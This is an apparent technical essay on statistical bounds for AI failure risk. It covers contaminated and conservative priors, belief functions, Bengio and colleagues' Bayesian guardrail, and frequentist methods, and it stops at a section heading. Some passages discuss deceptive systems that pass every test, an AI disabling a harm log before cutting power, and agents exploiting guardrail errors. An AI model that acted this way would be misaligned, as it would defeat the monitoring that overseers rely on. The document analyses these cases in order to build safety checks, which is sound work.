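With a base prior of 0.000001 and an ε of 0.01, u is about 0.01, ten thousand times the base prior. If the data are equally likely under "safe" and "unsafe", λ is 1 and the upper bound stays at about 0.01. If the data are 10,000 times less likely under "unsafe", the bound falls to about 0.000001. In the earlier example of a flawed system that fails once in a thousand runs, evidence that strong would take about 9,200 clean tests. Those tests would lower the base prior on its own to about one in ten billion, but they would lower the upper bound for the contaminated set only to about the base prior's value before testing.

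Without discriminating evidence, the bound can't fall below ε, the chance that the prior is mistaken. An engineer who claims a risk of one in a million from a prior alone must also claim that the chance of a mistake in that prior is under one in a million, which few people could defend for a new kind of system.

The calculation treats "unsafe" as one hypothesis. If a system could be unsafe in several ways, the worst mixture puts all of its share ε on the one that best predicted the evidence. If one of them is a deceptive system that passes every test, λ is 1 and the bound stays at about 0.01 after any number of clean tests. Anyone who thinks this is unreasonable has to restrict which contaminations are allowed and give an argument for excluding the deceptive system.

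On more ordinary questions, a little contamination of the prior changes the answer only slightly. Sivaganesan gives the example of a child who scores 115 on an intelligence test and a psychologist who wants the probability that the child's true ability is above the average of 100. He allows for 10% doubt about the base prior (ε = 0.1) and admits only priors that have a single peak in the same place as the base prior's and the same median. The posterior probability then lies between 0.89 and 0.91. The range is narrow partly because of those restrictions and partly because the probability is large compared with ε. If the probability were one in a million, the same ε would be 100,000 times as large as the probability.

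The range also widens when the data conflict with the base prior. In another of Sivaganesan's examples, the base prior puts a quantity near 0, and the measurement has a standard error of 1. If the measurement is 1, the posterior probability of the base prior's 95% interval ranges from 94.5% to 95.1% across the set. If the measurement is 3, it ranges from 86.1% to 96.3%. Using the base prior alone would give 95% in both cases.

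The choice of ε is still a judgement, and people who disagree about the prior may disagree about ε too. A set built around the sceptics' 0.001 would need an ε of about a quarter to include the concerned group's 0.25. A sceptic who accepted that value would be giving her own prior a one-in-four chance of being badly wrong, which is hard to reconcile with being a sceptic.

### Committing to one belief

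Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend and calculates the least favourable posterior consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that to specify a complete prior, she would have to add assumptions she can't justify. Those assumptions may do no harm when there is plenty of data, but they can determine the result when a system has had few failures or none.

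In the simplest version she commits to a single statement: "I have confidence θ that the failure rate is at most g." Here g is the engineers' goal. She might take θ from the record of similar systems, as the fraction that passed the same kind of verification and later proved free of safety faults. She does not say how θ is spread below g, or how the remaining 1 − θ is spread above it.

Suppose the system then passes n tests without a failure, and she wants to claim that its failure rate is at most p, where p is somewhat higher than g. An imaginary opponent chooses, from all the priors consistent with her statement, the one that leaves her least confident in the claim.

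He has to put a share θ somewhere between 0 and g. Clean tests favour low failure rates, so he puts all of it at g, where the tests help her least. He can put the other share anywhere above g. Between g and p it would count in favour of her claim, so he moves it above p. Far above p, the clean tests would soon rule it out, so he puts it only just above. Her lowest possible confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore

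θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Her odds start at θ to 1 − θ, and each clean test multiplies them by (1 − g)/(1 − p).

Suppose the goal is one failure in 10,000 runs, the claim is one in 1,000, and a regulator wants 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. Each clean test multiplies the odds by about 1.0009. An assessor with a θ of 0.9 starts at 9 to 1 and needs about 830 tests. One with a θ of 0.5 needs about 3,270, and one with a θ of 0.1 needs about 5,710. Even an assessor who gave the engineers one chance in a thousand of having met their goal would need about 10,940.

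The dispute about the prior is now a difference in how many tests are needed. The most and least confident of the first three assessors differ by 4,880 tests, so if each test takes a minute, the developer can satisfy both with about three and a half extra days of testing. The same happened in the earlier example of two hypotheses, but here the assessors don't have to agree on what a flawed system looks like. They only have to accept the worst case over everything they have left open.

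The method can't support a claim stricter than the goal. If p is below g, the opponent can put all of θ between them, and then no number of clean tests gives the assessor any confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the assessor never had grounds to claim anything better than g.

The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, independently of the others, in testing and in use. A deceptive system breaks that assumption, and a worst case over priors gives no protection when it does. The value of θ is also harder to defend for frontier AI than for the protection software of a nuclear plant, because there is no long record of similar systems that passed similar checks. (Zhao and colleagues apply the method to autonomous vehicles, for which the required failure rates are much lower and the tests run to millions of miles.)

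### A prior that is cautious for one claim only

An assessor may be able to defend more than one belief about the software's failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025) address this more general case in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into as many intervals as she likes and gives each interval a probability. The software then handles k demands correctly and fails on r. They derive the lowest probability that it will handle the next m demands without a failure, across all priors that fit the assessor's interval probabilities.

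In the worst case, each interval's probability sits at a single point. When there have been no failures, the position of these points depends on a critical failure rate, y. An interval below y has its probability at its upper end, an interval above y has it at its lower end, and the interval that contains y has it at y itself. The critical rate and the lowest probability of success, φ, satisfy

φ = (1 − y)ᵐ(m + k)/k

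The pattern makes intuitive sense because a system with a very low failure rate would do little damage, and one with a very high rate would probably have failed already. The assessor should therefore worry most about a rate in between. For the next single demand on a system that is probably good, y is a little above 1/k, or roughly one failure in a hundred after a hundred clean tests.

If the assessor has used only two intervals, a single failure reduces her worst-case confidence to zero, however many successes she has also observed. The opponent puts all of the lower interval's probability at a failure rate of exactly 0. A perfect system could not have failed, so the failure eliminates that probability, and the opponent moves the rest towards a system that always fails. To avoid this, she needs evidence for a third interval, which amounts to believing that the software is very reliable but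 not perfect.

As the prior is specified over finer intervals, the worst case converges on the ordinary Bayesian answer. With coarse intervals, the two can be far apart. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be free of failures. An assessor who accepts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad intervals needs to see 46,861.

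Salako and Muhammad stress that this kind of caution is "relative, not absolute". The worst prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative for one claim may be optimistic for another. To see the size of the error, suppose the assessor who has 90% confidence in a failure rate of at most 0.0001 has a system that has passed 100 tests. She might want to claim that its failure rate is at most 0.001, or to bound the probability that the next run fails.

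| Prior used | Confidence that the rate is at most 0.001 | Probability that the next run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for the claim about the rate | 91% | 0.00018 |
| Worst for the claim about the next run | 96% | 0.00049 |

The correct worst cases are 91% and 0.00049. If she used the second prior for the first claim, she would think she had passed the 95% threshold after 100 tests, when she needs about 830. If she used the first prior for the second claim, she would understate the risk by a factor of nearly three. Zhao and colleagues warned that such mix-ups always make the results too optimistic. A regulator should therefore ask for a new worst case for each claim rather than accept a developer's "conservative prior" and reuse it.

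Salako and Muhammad also distinguish conservatism from robustness. A robust Bayesian worries if the gap between the highest and lowest posterior is wide, while a conservative assessor asks only whether the worst value is acceptable. They note that the conservative rule is a special case of Γ-maximin, which favours the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's proposal that experts report Belief and Plausibility also leaves room for ignorance, but it starts from evidence rather than priors. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

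Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only the two blank sides are certain not to have one. If someone insisted on a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides and would close if you looked at them.

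For AI risk, he suggests that each expert divide a total of 1 into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The die would give 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He recovers a probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing the first part by the sum of the first two.

The same probability can come from very different divisions. The concerned group's 0.25 could come from an expert who assigns 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against it and 0 to ignorance, or from one who is almost wholly ignorant, with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group could even have the same Belief. The sceptics' probability would be 0.001 if their division were 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's would be 0.25 if theirs were 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about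 the case against it. Nobody asked the forecasters for these figures, so this is only a possibility, but it would be useful to ask for them in the next such exercise.

In the die example, Belief and Plausibility are also the lower and upper probability of a star, since the die must have between one and four stars. Lohn warns against reading them as probability bounds in general, because that reading can fail once an analyst combines evidence from several sources.

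Two experts might be 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will happen. If they represent confidence, the experts conflict wherever one predicts a catastrophe and the other rules it out, which has a weight of 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining weights, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

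| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The first row shows that the combined Belief can fail as a lower bound on the probability. One expert's Belief and Plausibility are 0.15 and 1, and the other's are 0.20 and 1. A probability of 0.25 fits both ranges but is below the combined Belief of 0.32. The rule treats the experts as independent sources of evidence, and 0.32 is the chance that at least one of them has good grounds for predicting a catastrophe. That is a sensible measure of the evidence, but the lowest probability compatible with both experts' ranges is 0.20.

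Dempster's rule in the second row gives an upper figure of 0.042, far below either expert's estimate. Multiplying the experts' odds gives the same answer, and Dempster's rule is a poor choice for the same reason when the experts have read the same arguments. Lohn recommends a form of geometric averaging for shared evidence. He acknowledges that the variety of rules is a shortcoming and that some of them can produce paradoxes. His main aim is clearer communication, and the three-part division may be useful for that even if nobody combines two such divisions.

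An analyst can get a safety bound by treating one assessor's Belief and Plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a set of priors, called a credal set, and updating every prior in it by Bayes' theorem. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Wasserman with this use of Belief and Plausibility in robust Bayesian analysis. If an assessor's Belief that a system is flawed is 0.001 and the Plausibility is 0.25, a thousand clean tests would lower the range to between 0.0004 and 0.11.

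## Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

An assessor can also take the worst case over theories of the world instead of over priors. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. The guardrail has a single prior over theories and updates it by Bayes' theorem. It uses the posterior only to decide which theories are still plausible, and blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under any of them. Bengio also helped propose guaranteed safe AI, and the guardrail could serve as the verifier in that scheme.

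Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members give a proposed action a 0.001 probability of harm and the tenth gives it 0.5. The average is about 0.05, which is ten times too low if the tenth member is right. The highest answer, 0.5, can't be too low, because whoever is right gave either that answer or a smaller one. Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the guardrail also needs a rule for when a theory is too implausible to count.

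Bengio wants this check to happen while the system is running. He argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that testing before release amounts to spot checks. Conditions in use may differ from those in the tests.

### How far the true theory can fall

Here, a theory is a probability distribution over everything the system will ever observe, including how later observations depend on earlier ones. The data therefore don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. The theorem assumes realizability, which means that the true theory is on the guardrail's list and has a prior above zero.

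The danger is that misleading data could push the true theory's posterior so low that the guardrail stops considering it. Let p be that posterior now. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' theorem multiplies p by P\*(z)/M(z). Here P\*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and M(z) is the average probability that all the theories gave to it, weighted by their posteriors. The inverse, 1/p, grows by the opposite factor, M(z)/P\*(z). Since the true theory generates the data, z occurs with probability P\*(z), and the expected value of the new inverse is

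Σ P\*(z) × (1/p) × M(z)/P\*(z) = (1/p) × Σ M(z) ≤ 1/p

where the sums run over the observations that the true theory allows. P\*(z) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1. So the inverse posterior of the true theory never rises on average, whatever its rivals are. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale.

For example, suppose the true theory and a single rival each have a posterior of 0.5, so the inverse is 2. The next test has an 80% chance of passing under the true theory and a 40% chance under the rival. A pass raises the true theory's posterior to 2/3 (inverse 1.5), and a failure lowers it to 1/4 (inverse 4). Weighted by the true theory's probabilities, the average inverse is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before.

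In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that a supermartingale that can't go below zero has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain Ville's inequality with a share price. If the price doesn't rise on average, buying at the start and selling after a hundredfold rise can't make money on average. That plan would make money if hundredfold rises happened more than 1% of the time, so their probability is at most 1%. In practice the bound is close to the true probability, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls it "quite tight".

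The inverse posterior starts at 1 divided by the true theory's prior. Setting c to 1/δ gives the result:

with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ × its prior

If a true theory has a prior of 0.001, there is thus at least a 99% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.00001. The guarantee has to hold at all times together because the guardrail checks the posterior before each action.

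This cannot be improved much in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only δ, its one rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs and the true theory has a small prior, its posterior probability falls to about δ times that prior, and no later evidence can restore it.

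### Which theories count as plausible

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Plausible if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 1 |
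| B | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.082 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

With α at 0.1, only A and B are plausible and the bound on harm is 0.002. The bound rises to 0.3 with α at 0.05 and to 0.9 with α at 0.01. The ordinary Bayesian estimate, the posterior-weighted average, is 0.043. Each bound is also the upper probability for the credal set containing every mixture of the plausible theories.

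The theorem shows how small α has to be. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is plausible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior. If α is less than that product, the true theory stays on the plausible list, and the highest harm probability on the list is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

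Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker bound that has no cutoff. It is the largest product, across all theories, of a theory's posterior and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ × the true theory's prior. In the example, the largest product is 0.024, from theory C. With δ at 0.01 and a prior of 0.001 on the true theory, the bound is 2,400, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. One advantage of the weaker bound is that approximating a posterior is much easier than finding every theory above a cutoff.

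For independent data from an unchanging source, there is a simpler result. If no two theories predict exactly the same data, the true theory's posterior tends to 1, so after some number of observations it is the largest of all. From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and that theory's harm probability will be at least the true one. (A theory with a smaller posterior than the truth can only win on the product by predicting more harm.)

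However, the result doesn't establish how many observations are enough. With fewer, the rule can badly underestimate the probability of harm. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.001 and predicts harm with probability 0.5, while a rival has a posterior of 0.999 and predicts harm with probability 0.001. The rule selects the rival, so the guardrail's estimate is 0.001, which is 500 times too low.

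### What the 99% refers to

The probability 1 − δ is a frequency under the true theory. In the earlier example of a system that is either sound (one failure in a million runs) or flawed (one in a thousand), the sceptical assessor gave "flawed" a prior of 0.001. If δ is 0.01, her α must be just under 0.00001. After about 4,600 clean tests, the flawed theory is no longer on her list of plausible theories, and her bound on the probability that the next run fails drops from one in a thousand to one in a million.

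If the system is flawed, it has about a 1% chance of passing that many tests in a row. If it does pass, the guardrail discards the correct theory and understates the risk a thousandfold. The theorem allows for this because it guarantees only that, if the same flawed system went through the whole process many times, the guardrail would keep the correct theory throughout in at least 99% of the runs.

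That doesn't make anyone 99% sure of the bound after seeing 4,600 clean tests. The sceptic now assigns a probability of 0.00001 to the flawed theory, and so to the bound being mistaken. Someone who started at 0.25 is now at 0.003, and someone who started at 0.99 is still at about 0.5. All three can accept the theorem. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds sets of hypotheses with the same mathematics and warns that such statements "should be read in the frequentist sense", even though the method uses a prior and a posterior.

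### Where the dispute about the prior returns

The guardrail settles part of the disagreement. Suppose the sceptical assessor, with a prior of 0.001 on the flaw, and the concerned assessor, with a prior of 0.25, both use a cutoff just under 0.00001.

| Clean tests | Sceptic's bound on failure at the next run | Concerned assessor's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
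| 11,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

After a thousand tests, the two assessors' best estimates for the next run still differ by a factor of about 80, but their bounds are identical. Once a theory is on the list, its weight doesn't affect the bound. The prior only affects when the theory leaves the list, and if the evidence doesn't distinguish between the theories, neither assessor ever removes it.

The drawback is that the cutoff depends on w, the prior of the true theory. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which introduced this kind of cutoff, proves that the true theory has at least a 1 − α/w chance of always staying on the list.

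| Prior of the true theory (w) | α must be below this for 99% | Guarantee if α is 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 99.996% |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 90% |
| One in a billion | 10⁻¹¹ | None |

An assessor needs only a minimum for w, the prior weight of the true theory. Any α below δ times that minimum will do, so people with different priors can share a guardrail if they agree on the minimum. The data can't provide that minimum, because they show which theories have gained weight but not which one is true, and anyone who could identify the true theory would not need a bound. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, and say that estimating w is "something we cannot offer general guidance on".

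Under Solomonoff's prior, even a theory that takes only 30 bits to express has a probability of about one in a billion. A theory of a power grid or an economy would take many thousands of bits. At 1,000 bits, α would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰³, which is so small that hardly any theory that fits the data would be implausible enough to ignore.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reply that w is "less of a bother than it appears". They suggest letting a trusted mentor control the system for a while, then treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each observation eliminates rivals with half the total weight, twenty observations raise the true theory's weight from one in a billion to about one in a thousand.

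This depends on how well the observations distinguish between the theories. Cohen and colleagues describe a case where they do so poorly, because one rival differs from the true theory only at the first step, another only at the second, and so on. Each observation then eliminates a single rival, and the true theory gains little weight. Theories on which a system behaves well until some later date have this form. Even after a successful warm-up, the assessor has to guess how much weight the true theory now has.

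When observations do distinguish between models, a tiny cutoff can be practical. Cohen and colleagues tested one on an AI that imitates a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of the agent's habits. It gives each possible choice the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and asks the agent with whatever probability is left over. The clients leave if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. If all the models started with equal weight, w was about 0.000002, so the chance of ever dropping the true model was below one in a hundred million.

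The general case is worse. If α shrinks in proportion to w, the upper bound Cohen and colleagues prove on how often the imitator asks for help grows roughly ten-thousandfold each time w falls tenfold.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid the need to know w by keeping every theory whose posterior is more than δ times its own prior. By Ville's inequality, the true theory passes this test at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever its prior was. One of their examples estimates how many of an urn's 1,000 balls are green. A prior that gives the right answer almost no weight makes the range of surviving answers wider but no less reliable. In *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) prove a version for any prior chosen before the data arrive. Their version also doesn't require independence, but it again assumes realizability.

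For a guardrail, this solution may be worse than the problem it solves. Kirschner and colleagues note that keeping every theory would also guarantee that the true one is included, but would be useless. A theory can agree with the true one about everything so far and still predict disaster from the next action. Its posterior then rises and falls in exact proportion to the true theory's, so as long as the true theory passes this test, the disaster theory does too, however small its prior. There can be such a theory for each new action. Bengio and colleagues' cutoff can remove these theories, but only because it relies on a prior that made them improbable to begin with.

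### Harm and recorded harm

Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories that no amount of ordinary data can separate. In one, "harm" means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that somebody has recorded harm. Suppose the harm is a blackout. As long as a log records blackouts accurately, the two theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

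If the log ever misses a blackout, the data favour the wrong theory. The first theory, which is correct, predicted an entry, while the second predicted whatever the log would show. The correct theory therefore loses weight just when the difference between the two begins to matter.

A guardrail that averages over theories underestimates the risk if the correct theory has a low prior. Suppose its prior is 0.01, and an AI proposes to disable the log and then cut the power. The correct theory assigns this plan a harm probability of nearly 1 and the other assigns it nearly 0, so the average is about 0.01. Under the cutoff rule, the bound is nearly 1 for any prior large enough to keep the correct theory on the list. As α approaches 0, the probability that both theories stay on the list until the log first fails approaches 1. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the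 guardrail can block the first attempt.

The proposal is most useful in this case, because people could argue about the prior indefinitely without changing the decision. But the protection lasts only until the first failure. If one act of tampering succeeds, or the log breaks by accident, the correct theory may drop off the list.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, a setup researchers call a bandit. Each arm has ten visible features that are either present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by treating them all as equally likely. Pulling an arm pays one unit for each paying feature it has, plus random noise that averages zero. The agent updates its beliefs after each pull and tends to choose the arms it expects to pay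 most.

The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold set at roughly the average payout of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. This is meant to resemble a company whose profits conflict with safety. An explosion ends the episode, which otherwise lasts at most 25 pulls.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails. Each guardrail rejected any pull whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a limit, and the episode ended if it rejected all ten arms. One guardrail used the true probability instead of an estimate. It allowed almost no explosions at strict limits but many at a limit of 0.1, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. A bound on the risk of each action can therefore permit a very high total risk.

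A second guardrail used the average over the posterior. With it, there were no explosions at strict limits but frequent ones at loose limits, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it used little more than the leading theory and rarely rejected anything, so explosions were common. The extra risk raised reward up to a point, but at a limit of 0.1, explosions eventually ended so many episodes early that reward began to fall. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, even at loose limits, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it performed much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as a very small α, although its assumptions did not hold here.

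In this experiment, the worst case over plausible theories had no clear advantage over the Bayesian average. The prior was exactly right, since the simulation drew the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 possibilities. This makes w about 0.001, so a 99% guarantee needs an α just below 0.00001. A fairer test would give the averaging guardrail a bad prior, because the cautious guardrail is supposed to help when the true theory has little weight.

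The researchers also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability, using an agent that pulled arms at random with no guardrail or explosions. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, though the theorem guarantees nothing for α above about 0.001. The bound held mostly on the safer pulls. When the true probability of an explosion was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. A high overall success rate can therefore hide failures on the actions that are most important to block.

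### From the theorem to a working guardrail

With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues list several problems with building a usable system. It would have to approximate the posterior over an enormous number of theories, then search for the most cautious plausible theory before each action. A complete theory of the world is too large to handle, so the system would have to use partial explanations, as people do when they think about what might go wrong. It would also have to translate written safety rules into events that can be assigned probabilities. Finally, a neural network that estimates the bound will make mistakes, and the agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them.

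They also want a limit on overcaution, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest using a mentor to demonstrate safe behaviour. Cohen and Hutter had already studied an agent that plans for the worst of its most probable theories and sometimes hands control to a mentor. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help tends to zero.

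Bengio is hopeful about the computational problems because the estimates should approach the true posterior as computing power grows, even without more data. But more computing power would not raise the prior of the true theory, so choosing α would be as hard as before.

His group's later work focuses on the approximation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a network to match the Bayesian posterior by a method that never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that underestimates harm in the coordinated way a catastrophe would require. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, multiplied by how much training could increase that share. They argue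 that both factors are small but do not measure either.

This guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the true theory. The paper says that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems", and it treats a neutral prior as an assumption. The guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it gives no answer. Both predictions are averages over theories, so incorrect theories can again outweigh a correct one that has a low probability.

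## The case for guarantees that need no prior

The guardrail worked only for assessors who could put a minimum on the true theory's prior. Many statisticians would avoid this requirement by not using a prior. On their view, a safety bound is trustworthy if the procedure that produced it is rarely wrong, whether the system is safe or dangerous. The assessor estimates how often her method would mislead her, not how likely this system is to be flawed. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman developed this approach in the 1930s. Its supporters are called frequentists because their probabilities are frequencies over repeated use of a procedure.

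The main requirement for a guarantee that needs no prior is coverage, which is how often a procedure's bounds contain the true value over repeated use. A procedure with 95% coverage must contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Its average coverage is therefore also at least 95% under any prior, so people with priors of 0.001 and 0.25 can both accept the guarantee.

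### Three divided by n

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester finds the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand tests with no failures give a limit of 0.003. One failure in the n tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, and two would raise it to about 6.3/n.

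Drug companies use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient had during a trial. If none of 300 patients had liver failure, the upper limit on the risk is 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators prefer the rule to rates of spontaneous reports, although the rule can overstate how common an unobserved side effect is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, since the formula gives the same limit whether a side effect was absent or unnoticed.

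A Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely gets almost the same limit, 3/(n + 1). She would say she is 95% sure the rate is below this limit, while the frequentist says only that the method gives a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time.

A developer can invalidate this guarantee by choosing which results to report. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a system, each with a true failure rate just above 0.003. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing a thousand tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get a thousand clean tests in a row from almost any system. Methods based on Ville's inequality let her check the results after every run and stop whenever she likes, but she still has to count every failure.

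### Starting with no opinion

An assessor with no opinion about a failure rate can learn from data with frequentist methods, but not with robust Bayesian analysis. The Bayesian analysis would require her to keep every prior, so her range for the rate would stay at 0 to 1 whatever she observed. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for updating her beliefs.

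Each possible failure rate can be given a plausibility equal to the p-value of a significance test. This is the probability, if that rate is the true one, of getting a result that fits it no better than the actual result does. A broader claim is as plausible as the most plausible rate it includes. Belief in a claim is one minus the plausibility of its opposite.

In a one-sided version of the method, the plausibility of a rate p after n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a thousand clean tests, a rate of 0.001 has a plausibility of 0.37 and a rate of 0.01 has a plausibility of 0.00004. No rate above 0.003 has a plausibility of more than 0.05, so belief that the rate is at most 0.003 is 0.95. Belief that the rate is above 0.003 is 0, because a rate of zero has a plausibility of 1. Both beliefs were 0 before the tests.

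Martin and colleagues prove that the true rate has a plausibility of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and likewise for any other threshold. The set of rates with a plausibility above 0.05 therefore contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

While the rule of three applies to events that either happen or don't, conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can put a limit on the size of a loss. Suppose an AI agent has completed 999 tasks and its owner has recorded the loss from each. The owner wants a limit that the next task's loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding, so he uses the tenth-largest loss. If the next task comes from the same source as the others, its loss is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability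 of 1%.

He needs no prior and no theory of how losses arise, but the tasks must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 losses is equally probable. That assumption fails if users give the agent harder tasks after release. The 1% is also an average over all tasks. If one task in a hundred involves a production database, the limit could be too low for all of those and still meet the guarantee.

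The method can't certify risks much smaller than one divided by the number of past tasks. After 999 tasks, the next loss has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest so far. To set a limit with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded, the owner needs at least 999,999 past tasks. With fewer, the method can't guarantee any finite limit at that risk level.

### A poor prior that costs width

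The rule of three also assumes that the developer fixed the system before testing it. If she used the test data to choose the system, it may have done well on that data by luck. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow for this. The computer scientist David McAllester proved the first of these bounds in the late 1990s.

Before seeing the data, the developer assigns a weight to every system that training might produce. These weights are the prior, P. Training then yields new weights, Q, which the literature calls a posterior even if they don't come from Bayes' theorem. With n independent samples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every possible Q at once:

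true error ≤ observed error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

This is McAllester's form with a later refinement. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new weights Q have moved from the old weights P. If training puts all the weight on a single system with prior weight w, the divergence is ln(1/w).

With a million samples, no observed errors and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.003 for a divergence of 10 and about 0.022 for a divergence of 1,000. The bound is valid in both cases, though it is looser when the prior gave the chosen system very little weight.

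The prior weight has a small effect on the limit because it enters through a logarithm. If one developer gave the chosen system a weight of 0.25 and another gave it 0.001, their limits would be 0.0026 and 0.0031. Under Solomonoff's prior, the guardrail needed a cutoff below 10⁻³⁰³ for a theory that takes 1,000 bits to express. A trained system with the same prior weight as that theory has a divergence of 693 and a limit of 0.019. With no observed errors, a sharper version of the bound lowers that limit to 0.0007.

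However, the guardrail limits the probability of harm from one proposed action in circumstances that may be new, while PAC-Bayes limits the average error on cases drawn from the same source as the sample. PAC-Bayes also requires someone who can tell whether the system erred on each of the million sampled cases. Its prior has a different role too, dividing an allowance for luck among the possible systems, so the developer doesn't have to believe it.

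### Satellites and false confidence

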